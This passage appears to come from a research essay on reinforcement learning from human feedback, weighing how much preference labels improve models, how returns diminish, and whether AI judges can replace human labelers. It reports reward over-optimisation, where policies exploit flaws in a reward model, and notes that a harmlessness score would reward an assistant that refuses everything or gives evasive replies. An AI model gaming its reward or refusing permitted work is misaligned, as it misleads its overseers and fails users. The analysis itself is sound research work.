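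| Benchmark | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | 1.3B after demonstrations | InstructGPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (% true and informative, scored automatically) | 19.3 | 25.1 | 26.7 | 28.5 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with a reference summary) | 18.2 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| QuAC (questions about a passage, F1 score) | 32.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| SST (positive or negative sentence, % correct) | 59.2 | 89.8 | 87.3 | 81.2 |

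Making GPT-3 135 times larger raised its summary score by only 1.4 points. Fine-tuning the small model on demonstrations raised it by 1.6 points, so this slight improvement counts as equivalent to making the model more than 130 times larger. On QuAC, where size mattered more, neither demonstrations nor rankings brought the small model anywhere near the large one.

The table also shows that the small model beat the large one on TruthfulQA and summaries before it was trained on any rankings. Preference labels therefore can't account for the gain of more than 130 on these benchmarks, though they raised both scores further. On SST, the small InstructGPT did worse than the model trained only on demonstrations.

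Even the three benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI's table gives identical scores for news and Reddit summaries in all twelve versions of the model, which is almost certainly a copying error. ROUGE, the measure used for both, is a poor guide to quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their supervised models, and on about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from their feedback models. Two outside researchers pointed out that the automatic scores on TruthfulQA overstated the gains from reinforcement learning, according to the acknowledgements in the conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When people rated the answers, the small InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 of the same size disappeared.

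The preference ratings are also biased toward InstructGPT, because reinforcement learning trained it to produce answers that labelers would choose, and the test then measured which answers labelers chose. The model fine-tuned on demonstrations had only learned to imitate. Davidson and colleagues therefore call the preference measure "overly optimistic". It is still a sensible way to find out which answers people like, but a gain on it doesn't mean that InstructGPT had the abilities of a model trained with thousands of times more compute.

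GPT-3 also used its training compute inefficiently. By a rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues quote, the same compute would have been best used to train a smaller model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as OpenAI used. This inflates the ratio, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on too much text for its size, which lowers it.

Their results for chain-of-thought prompting, another technique, which asks a model to reason step by step, show how much the choice of models can matter. They first used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size, and estimated gains of about 9 or more on several tests. With Anthropic models that they expected to be better trained, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. The second set of tests also had less mathematics, so better training explains only part of the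 drop.

### The missing comparison at equal cost

The money spent on preference labels could have bought more or better demonstrations instead. Neither of OpenAI's studies tested that alternative, so even a perfect measurement of InstructGPT's lead over the fine-tuned model would not show which was the better use of the money.

In the summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues paid for thousands of hours of comparisons, but the demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They considered it "prohibitively expensive" to pay for as many hours of careful writing.

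InstructGPT came closer to a fair test because the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. But it used the rankings in addition to the demonstrations, and the rankings covered 33,000 prompts, compared with 13,000 for the demonstrations. The 73.4% win rate therefore measures the effect of adding a large amount of human work to a smaller amount. It doesn't show whether the model would have improved as much if the contractors had spent their ranking hours writing more demonstrations.

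There is some evidence that more demonstrations would have helped. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to look up answers with a web browser, partly by imitating people who did the same. According to Davidson and colleagues, training it on eight times as many demonstrations improved it more than increasing its size from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The models in that experiment were trained on at most about 6,200 demonstrations, so the benefit might have been smaller for InstructGPT, which started with twice as many.

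Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons to expect that imitation would still fall short. One is that training a model to reproduce a text doesn't separate important errors from unimportant ones, so the model gets no stronger signal to avoid inventing a fact than to avoid choosing the wrong synonym. Preference labels can separate them, because a labeler can reject a summary with an invented fact and overlook an odd word.

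The other reason is that a model trained to imitate learns from the bad examples along with the good. Better writers would reduce this problem, but even paid contractors make mistakes. In one demonstration that Ouyang and colleagues print, the contractor had to find a positive and a negative trend in a news report about unemployment. The report gave the previous week's jobless claims as 866,000, and the contractor wrote 860,000. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy that error. Someone comparing two answers could have noticed the error and chosen the other answer.

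An equal-cost test would therefore probably have narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot, but it's hard to say whether it would have closed it. The result should also depend on the task. A person can write a two-sentence summary almost as quickly as they can read the post and compare two summaries, so demonstrations are relatively cheap for summarization. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to have the advantage where a good example takes a lot of skill or time to write. Other models now write most of the demonstrations in recipes such as Tülu 3, so few developers still have to choose between paying people to write and paying them to compare, which makes the original test less relevant.

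### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

Preference labels could improve a model by teaching it new skills or by getting it to use skills it already has. The success of the few-shot prompt strongly suggests the second, because a handful of examples can hardly have taught GPT-3 new skills.

The SST benchmark shows the same thing on a task with right answers. Given only the question, the smallest GPT-3 classified 59% of sentences correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. With worked examples in the prompt it reached 84%, about as high as the same model scored after training on demonstrations or rankings. The model could already distinguish praise from criticism, and the examples mostly showed it what the task was.

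InstructGPT also followed instructions in areas where its labelers had given it almost no feedback. Its training prompts were almost all in English, but it could often answer requests in other languages, and it could explain computer code. It must have learned those languages and programming in its original training. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could do these tasks too but needed more careful prompting. In one example they print, GPT-3 was asked what a list in a short program was for and replied with four multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of its attempts. The transfer wasn't complete. When the researchers asked for a story in Swedish about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote it in English but kept calling the frog a "groda", the Swedish word.

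The summarisation study tests this more directly. As an alternative to reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues had the supervised model write many summaries of a post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the model, so the supervised model could already write every summary it selects. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality. So, at least up to the level that sampling can reach, reinforcement learning mostly made the model produce its better summaries more reliably. That is useful because writing dozens of drafts for every request takes a lot of computation.

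*LIMA* (2023) turned this idea into a general claim, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities during its original training, and later tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers used 1,000 demonstrations, a thirteenth as many as InstructGPT used, and no preference labels. They gathered the demonstrations from online question-and-answer forums and their own writing, choosing varied questions but keeping every answer in the style of a helpful assistant.

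If the hypothesis is right, demonstrations and comparisons are both worth less, since neither would add much to what a model can do. Comparisons would also be easier to replace, because a few good examples can convey a consistent style.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested whether tuning provides only style. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school-level maths problems or questions that require combining several facts. The copies trained on a specific task did much better at it than the copy trained on general examples. The content of the examples therefore matters as well as their style, and a model that already sounds like an assistant may still have a lot of room to improve at maths.

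This doesn't prove that the task-specific examples taught the model any new mathematics. A thousand worked solutions may mainly show a model that it should write out its steps, which brings out ability it already has. One way to test this is to give a base model many attempts at each problem. In the 2026 experiment that allowed 20 attempts per problem, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved slightly more school-level problems than the tuned version, so tuning had not extended what it could do at that level. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's large gain on harder problems suggests that tuning did add new ability, though it may only have made very rare successes common.

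The few-shot result also holds for newer models. In the 2025 comparison of prompting with instruction tuning, the larger base models scored fairly close to their tuned versions when their prompts contained worked examples. The remaining gap reflects all of the tuning, and preference labels were at most one part of that. Prompting also costs more to run than tuning, because the model has to process the examples again with every request. Davidson and colleagues estimate that few-shot prompting made a model between 5 and 50 times as expensive to run on the three benchmarks they examined, whereas InstructGPT cost no more to run than GPT-3.

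InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate isolates the effect of preference labels more cleanly than any of these experiments. It shows that people clearly noticed the difference the labels made, even in a model already trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The evidence on abilities suggests that the labels mostly taught the model which of its possible answers people wanted, which might take far fewer labels than teaching it a new skill.

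## How much does each additional label improve the model?

In experiments since 2020, the first few thousand preference labels have generally helped a lot and later ones much less, as we would expect if labels mostly teach a model which of its possible answers people want. Each doubling of the dataset improves the model by roughly the same amount, so a developer with 100,000 labels needs about ten times as many new ones as a developer with 10,000 to get the same gain. The gain also depends on which answers people compare, and using an algorithm to choose them well may reduce the number of labels needed by 90%.

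### Doubling the labels or doubling the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models for summarising Reddit posts, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. They then tested how well each model predicted human choices it had not seen. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

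Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels, which is three doublings, raised accuracy by about 3.3 points. Gaining one more point took about 7,000 new labels when starting from 8,000, and would have taken about 56,000 when starting from 64,000. Doubling the model's size improved accuracy about as much as roughly tripling the number of labels.

Given that tradeoff, a larger reward model was probably a better use of money than more labels. Tripling the dataset would have required paying for about 130,000 more comparisons, twice as many as the researchers already had. A larger reward model needs more computing during training, but it doesn't make the finished assistant more expensive to run.

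These rates can't hold indefinitely, because people disagree about many pairs. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the labels was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

### A million comparisons at Meta

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as in the summarisation study, for the chat versions of its open Llama 2 models. The comparisons came in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta hired more annotators and they became faster.

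Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy was still rising when the collection ended after a million comparisons, although the last few batches were far larger than the first. Larger models did better with the same number of labels.

On Meta's own helpfulness test, the final reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators only 63.2% of the time. GPT-4, given a one-line instruction to choose the better answer and none of Meta's labels, agreed 58.6% of the time. Meta's reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs in which they called one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those in which they were unsure or saw a negligible difference.

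Those hard pairs became much more common as the project went on. Annotators were comparing answers from successive versions of the model, and as it improved, both answers were more often good. A late label therefore tended to contain less information than an early one, even before accounting for how many labels the reward model had already seen.

Meta made its reward model slightly more accurate by using the strength of each preference. A modified loss function pushed the scores of two responses further apart when annotators reported a clear difference between them, which raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. This gain is about half of what doubling the labels added in the summarisation study, and it came at almost no extra cost.

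Human demonstrations lost their value sooner. Meta stopped collecting them after 27,540 because the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as those its annotators wrote. Meta suggested shifting annotation effort to comparisons.

### Free votes as a substitute

Internet forums contain far more human preferences than any company has paid for. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange to make about 15 million pairs of answers, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other datasets.

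More votes steadily improved the models' ability to spot answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, mainly the larger models improved. The researchers found no trend on tests of subjective preferences, such as the choices of people chatting with AI models. They think this is partly because more training made the models less influenced by style, while some of the tests rewarded long or elaborate answers.

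The forum votes were most useful for training a model before fine-tuning it on a smaller set of human labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human-labeled datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. Starting from the forum-trained model improved results on many tests by more than 5%, and the benefit was larger when there were fewer labels. A developer with only a few thousand labels can therefore make up for some of the shortage with free forum votes.

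The source of the votes mattered too. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, it scored 84.4 with pairs from StackExchange, 77.0 with pairs from Reddit and 69.0 with pairs from Quora. When trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board, it scored 83.3, even though the test covers much more than mathematics.

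### Why a higher score can mean a worse assistant

All these results concern the reward model. Meta's researchers argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves the assistant. But the assistant's quality also depends on how hard the developer trains it against the reward model, because training too hard leads to over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to demonstrate the problem. They trained several policies against an early reward model, with different penalties for drifting from the starting model, and asked labelers to compare the results with the Reddit authors' summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with harder training labelers liked them less and less, until the reward model was giving high scores to summaries that people disliked.

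Measuring the whole curve this way would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they set aside a tenth of these for testing. They trained smaller reward models on the rest, then optimized policies against those models, tracking the gold score during optimization.

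The gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted it well, one for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here R is the improvement in gold score, and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The coefficient α reflects how much the policy gains by following the reward model, and β reflects how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where the improvement is α²/4β. Halving β would let the policy move twice as far before the gold score began to fall, and would double the maximum improvement.

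More labels produced higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but training once on four times as many labels improved it substantially.

In this experiment, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, so it didn't substitute for more labels. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

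The gold model always gave the same answer to the same question, whereas human labelers often disagree with each other. The threshold of 2,000 could therefore be higher with real people, or it could be lower with today's better base models. Since the gold model and the smaller ones were all GPT-3 models, they may all have missed flaws that people would have noticed.

DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model, but it still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

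### When more training data stops helping

"More data" can mean more labels for the reward model or more unlabeled prompts for the policy to train on. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) varied both, using versions of GLM with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters.

As policies trained on more than 200,000 prompts, their scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely moved, although the reward kept rising. Having the policy write more answers to each prompt also helped little. The 9-billion-parameter model started with an average of 50.7 on five benchmarks. Training it with a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 53.5 with four answers per prompt and 53.6 with sixteen.

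Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. This is probably partly because a larger model already gives better answers, which leaves less for the reward model to correct. If so, the same set of labels becomes less valuable as base models improve.

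On general chat, however, the smaller reward model produced a clearly better assistant. Hou and colleagues suspect this was because the larger one had learned the noise in the preference data. This is a reason not to read too much into the 1.8 points of accuracy gained by doubling a reward model's size.

For the same number of training examples, covering more questions consistently produced a better reward model. The researchers had 11,000 mathematics questions and compared using all of them with a few solutions each to using fewer questions with 40 solutions each. For example, five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions both make 55,000 examples. This result is useful to anyone planning to buy labels, but the experiment used right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, not human preferences. Variety might matter less for preferences, because a person's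 taste in answers might carry over from one prompt to the next more easily than mathematical knowledge does.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same limit at the technology company ByteDance. They increased the number of practice prompts from one million to six million and saw no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

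The cause seems to have been errors in the reward model, which more prompts couldn't correct. It rated the policy's answers above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read them, many were worse and contained patterns that the reward model scored highly. Keeping only the lowest-scoring tenth of the five million new prompts, and starting the training with mathematics and programming, gave better results than the original million prompts alone.

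### Half the gain from the first 10,000 labels

None of these studies gave a clear rule for how the number of labels affects the final answers. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) looked for one by varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold standard. The researchers trained reward models with only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

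They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, M:

$$\text{improvement} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the labels can at most identify the best of 2M random draws. As the number of draws grows, the average quality of the best one rises very slowly, following the square-root-logarithmic curve. It is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

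The improvement is also limited by how far the policy may move from its starting point. This limit grows with the square root of K, the allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the smaller of the two limits applies. Extra labels therefore don't help when K is too small, and raising K without enough labels brings no improvement and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log M.

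The table shows where the gain comes from according to their formula. For comparison, it includes the shares that a plain logarithm and a straight line would predict.

| Labels | Share of total gain, square-root-log | Plain log | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 29% | 26% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 45% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 67% | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 82% | 33% |
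| 300,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

About half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels comes from the first 10,000. The other half takes 290,000 more.

The data clearly rule out the straight line but barely distinguish between the two logarithmic curves. For the smallest reward model, the square-root version explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm 99.0%. When the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted that model slightly better. The choice between the two curves hardly matters for a developer deciding how many labels to buy.

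The researchers used no human labels, and they only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, without training any policies. They added labels by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the gain may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. The theory also assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose which pairs to compare next.

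### Fresh labels for a changing model

Developers often collect labels in rounds. Before each new version of Llama 2's chat model, Meta had annotators compare answers from the latest version, because a reward model becomes less accurate once the chat model starts writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Gao and colleagues estimated what this is worth. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up all k of them gives:

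$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Collecting the labels in k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances simply add up. The researchers didn't test either assumption.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the idea much further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on demonstrations but not on preference labels. Their baseline was offline training, where the starting model writes all the answers to be compared before any reinforcement learning begins. Their method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, so each comparison used answers from an up-to-date policy.

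Earlier attempts at such continuous training tended to collapse after a while. The researchers prevented this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to the training signal for each answer. Without the nudge, an answer's signal is its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. The signals for the two answers in a pair then cancel out, so training raises the probability of one answer as strongly as it lowers the probability of the other. The nudge shifts training slightly toward making answers more likely.

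### How the algorithm chooses a pair

The method also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model contained 100 small networks with different random starting values, and each predicted how likely one answer was to beat the other. The method then sent for labeling the pair on which their predictions varied most.

A label is more useful when the networks disagree than when they are all uncertain. If half of the 100 networks are confident in the first answer and half in the second, the label will show which half is wrong. If all of them give each answer a 50% chance, the algorithm would learn little from one more label.

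In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so a label shows which one is preferred. Random selection would use some of the labels on pairs like the first.

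This method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the model that offline training produced with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods for choosing pairs had reduced the number of labels needed two- to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts.

### Why real savings may be smaller

The "human" choices in this experiment were simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both answers, and the winner was drawn at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. This adds some realistic noise to the choices, but the underlying scores are perfectly consistent, whereas real annotators differ in their tastes. The same simulator also scored the final models, so a policy that had learned to exploit its weaknesses would have looked successful.

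The baseline, offline training, was also weak. Companies that collect labels in rounds, as Meta did, already get some of the benefit of fresh comparisons. The researchers tested a version that retrained everything after each 25,600 labels, and it did better than offline training, so the saving over current practice is probably less than tenfold. They also chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the method exactly, which makes it harder to check.

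The paper's estimate of a 1,000-fold saving in labels is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both to predict that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with offline training. But the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond its data.

The ratio is so large mainly because the offline curve is nearly flat. Under the projection, a 50-fold increase in labels with the new method is equivalent to a 5,000-fold increase with the old one. Compute-equivalent gains can become enormous for the same reason. The tenfold saving deserves much more confidence than the projection because it was measured, though only in simulation.

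The method would also be awkward to use with real people, because reaching 20,000 labels in groups of 64 takes more than 300 updates, and each update has to wait for the annotators. Stiennon and colleagues had instead moved from continuous collection to large batches, one of two changes meant to improve label quality. Pairs that are hard to predict might also be harder for annotators to judge, which could lead to more mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that some methods therefore choose the annotator along with the comparison. They add that nobody has fully studied how well the mathematical approximations behind many of these methods work for large neural networks.

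### What one more label is worth

The value of another label depends on what the training algorithm does with it, so there is no fixed price at which labels stop being worthwhile. If a developer adds randomly chosen pairs of old answers to a dataset of several hundred thousand, each new label helps very little. A label that takes a person the same time helps more when the answers come from the current policy and the reward model can't yet tell which one people would prefer.

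Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales poorly, and their evidence is convincing for a fixed reward model. But the simulation suggests that much of the flattening in the curves comes from repeatedly asking about things the model has already learned. A better algorithm can avoid some of that, but returns still diminish, since even the new method's fitted curve flattens as the win rate approaches 100%.

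For most developers, a few tens of thousands of well-chosen comparisons probably improve a model more than several hundred thousand collected all at once on an old model's answers. The most valuable labels are the hardest to get from people, because someone has to judge the newest answers before training can continue. An AI judge can do that in seconds, so faster training makes AI labels more attractive even where human labels are slightly better.

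## Do AI labels train assistants as good as those trained on human labels?

For short summaries and general chat, AI labels mostly seem to train assistants as good as those trained on human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers trained one copy of a small model on human labels and another on labels from an AI judge, and people liked the two about equally. A 2025 experiment with a stronger judge also found nearly equal results, but human labels did better for dialogue after the researchers cleaned them. Neither experiment tested specialist work, and the human labels came from paid annotators without special expertise.

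Anthropic had already used AI labels in its Constitutional AI method in 2022, but mixed them with human labels and didn't compare the two sources. Google designed its experiment to make that comparison.

### How the judge makes a label

Google's main judge was PaLM 2 L, the large version of a language model the company released in 2023. Its prompt contained instructions, sometimes followed by worked examples, and then a Reddit post or conversation, two candidate answers, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Summary=". The model would naturally continue with "1" or "2". The researchers rescaled its probabilities for those two tokens to add up to 1, so a label might be 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second.

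For summaries and helpful dialogue, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. For summaries, the researchers prompted it to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and to explain which summary was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt and read off the two probabilities. The explanations could be wrong. For example, the judge faulted one summary for saying that the poster's girlfriend had graduated from college, although the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

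The order of the answers also affected the judge's choice, a problem called position bias. To measure it, the researchers showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. A judge that picks the same position both times has chosen a different answer each time.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels (summaries) | Same position chosen both times | Position it usually favoured in those cases |
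|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

The researchers averaged the probabilities from the two orders to cancel the bias. Suppose a judge heavily favors whichever answer comes second. It might give answer A a 15% chance of being better when A comes first and 95% when A comes second. The average is 55%, a slight preference for A.

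The reward model then learned from these averages instead of from simple choices. If q is the judge's averaged probability that A is better, the loss for the pair is:

$$\text{loss} = -q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

With an ordinary human label, q is 1 or 0, so one of the two terms in the loss is zero. With q = 0.95, the loss is lowest when A scores 2.9 points higher than B. With q = 0.55, it is lowest when the gap is only 0.2 points. A judge that contradicts itself therefore mostly produces labels that treat the two answers as nearly equal, which does less harm than confident mistakes would.

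### Tuning the judge took some human labels

For each task, the researchers tried different prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs and kept the one whose labels matched the human labels most often. The best prompts reached 78.0% agreement for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. A prompt that just asked which answer was better reached 76.1%, 67.8% and 69.4%, so careful wording added only 1 to 3 points.

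Some popular techniques made the judge worse. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the results of 16 separately generated explanations also lowered it, to between 72.8% and 76.2% depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed.

The AI judge was probably somewhat less reliable than a good human labeler, even on summaries, the task that suited it best. It agreed with human labels 78% of the time, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compares favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's summarisation study. But the researchers tested the judge only on pairs of summaries where the human labeler had been highly confident. People also agree more often on easy pairs, up to about 85% of the time in OpenAI's study.

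### What people thought of the answers

The policy in every test was PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model than the main judge. For summaries, the researchers used OpenAI's dataset of 92,000 comparisons. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, each with more than 40,000 comparisons. They kept the pairs of answers and replaced only the labels. For each task, they then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and ran the same reinforcement learning against both.

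Human raters ranked the answers without knowing which policy had written them. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy in each row, with the rate corrected for answer length in brackets. "Baseline" means the model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels vs baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
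| AI labels vs human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels was statistically significant before correcting for summary length. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human labels. Correcting for length removed about half of each model's lead over the baseline on summaries, but it barely changed how the two compared.

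The researchers also read the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for a poster who hadn't given one. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the poster had asked no such question. When annotators ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, there was no significant difference between the two policies.

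Training on AI labels produced more harmless answers than training on human labels. People rated each answer separately and judged 88% of the answers from the policy trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. Correcting for answer length widened the lead slightly, to 91% against 78%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the AI labels produced a better assistant, because the harmless rate ignores helpfulness. A model that refused every request would score 100%. The judge's prompt may even have led it to prefer evasive replies. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, a user asked how to embezzle money, and the less harmful reply said "I'm afraid that's not how it works" and asked the user to explain more. A fair comparison would also have measured how useful the harmless answers were.

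### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

Reward models trained on human labels predicted new human labels better than those trained on AI labels did, on all three tasks:

| Task | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | Lead of human labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 76.0% | 8.2 |
| Harmlessness | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 |

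The human-trained reward models had an advantage in the accuracy test because the test labels came from the same datasets as their training labels. They could learn the habits of those annotators, which the people who rated the final answers may not have shared. That may be why their 8-point lead in accuracy on helpfulness brought no visible benefit.

Reward model accuracy was also misleading when the researchers compared two sets of AI labels for summaries. The reward model trained on labels from a plain prompt was 77.9% accurate, and the one trained on labels from a detailed prompt was 74.2% accurate. Yet people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time. Anyone choosing between human and AI labels should therefore compare the finished assistants.

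### When the judge is no bigger than the model it trains

A small model might improve under a large judge only because the judge is more capable. To test this, the researchers replaced the PaLM 2 L judge with PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy. People still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% with the large judge.

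In Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, the ability to judge reliably appears only with GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 still falls short.

 Short summaries evidently demand less of a judge, since a model that agreed with people only 62.7% of the time could still improve them.

The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model. In this variant, direct RLAIF, the judge reads each new answer during reinforcement learning and rates it from 1 to 10. As with the comparisons, the score comes from the model's probabilities:

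$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

If the judge gives 7 a 60% chance and 8 a 40% chance, the score is 7.4. The researchers rescaled these scores to between −1 and 1 and used them as the reward. Direct scoring avoids relying on a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes. But the judge has to run on every answer, so the researchers used the small PaLM 2 XS to save compute.

Direct scoring beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries. When people compared it directly with the version that trained a reward model on labels from the same small judge, they preferred direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

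On helpful dialogue, the policy trained with direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time. The judge was exactly the same model as the starting policy, so the gain didn't come from a larger model. The policy trained on more than 40,000 human comparisons beat the same baseline 64% of the time. The researchers didn't compare the two policies directly, but the figures suggest that on this test the model's own scores were about as useful for training as the human labels.

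The PaLM 2 judges had all learned to follow instructions, but none had been through reinforcement learning. This makes Google's result stronger evidence that developers can do without human preference labels than a similar result with a judge such as GPT-4o would be. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on human preferences, so it may pass on what it learned from those earlier labels. The PaLM 2 judges could still draw on human-written text and instructions, and on the few thousand labels used to choose their prompts.

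### Could the test have missed a difference?

A tie between AI and human labels is convincing only if the test could have detected a real difference, and the result with the small judge raises some doubt that it could. After correcting for length, the policies trained with the small and large judges each beat the baseline 59% of the time, though the large judge agreed with people far more often. If label quality mattered so little, AI labels may not have needed to be very good to match the results of human labels.

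Direct comparisons between policies seem to have been more sensitive. The two summary prompts differed by only 1.9 points in agreement with people, yet raters preferred the policy trained with one prompt to the policy trained with the other 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Neither the policy trained on AI labels nor the one trained on human labels won their direct comparison, so a large difference between them is unlikely.

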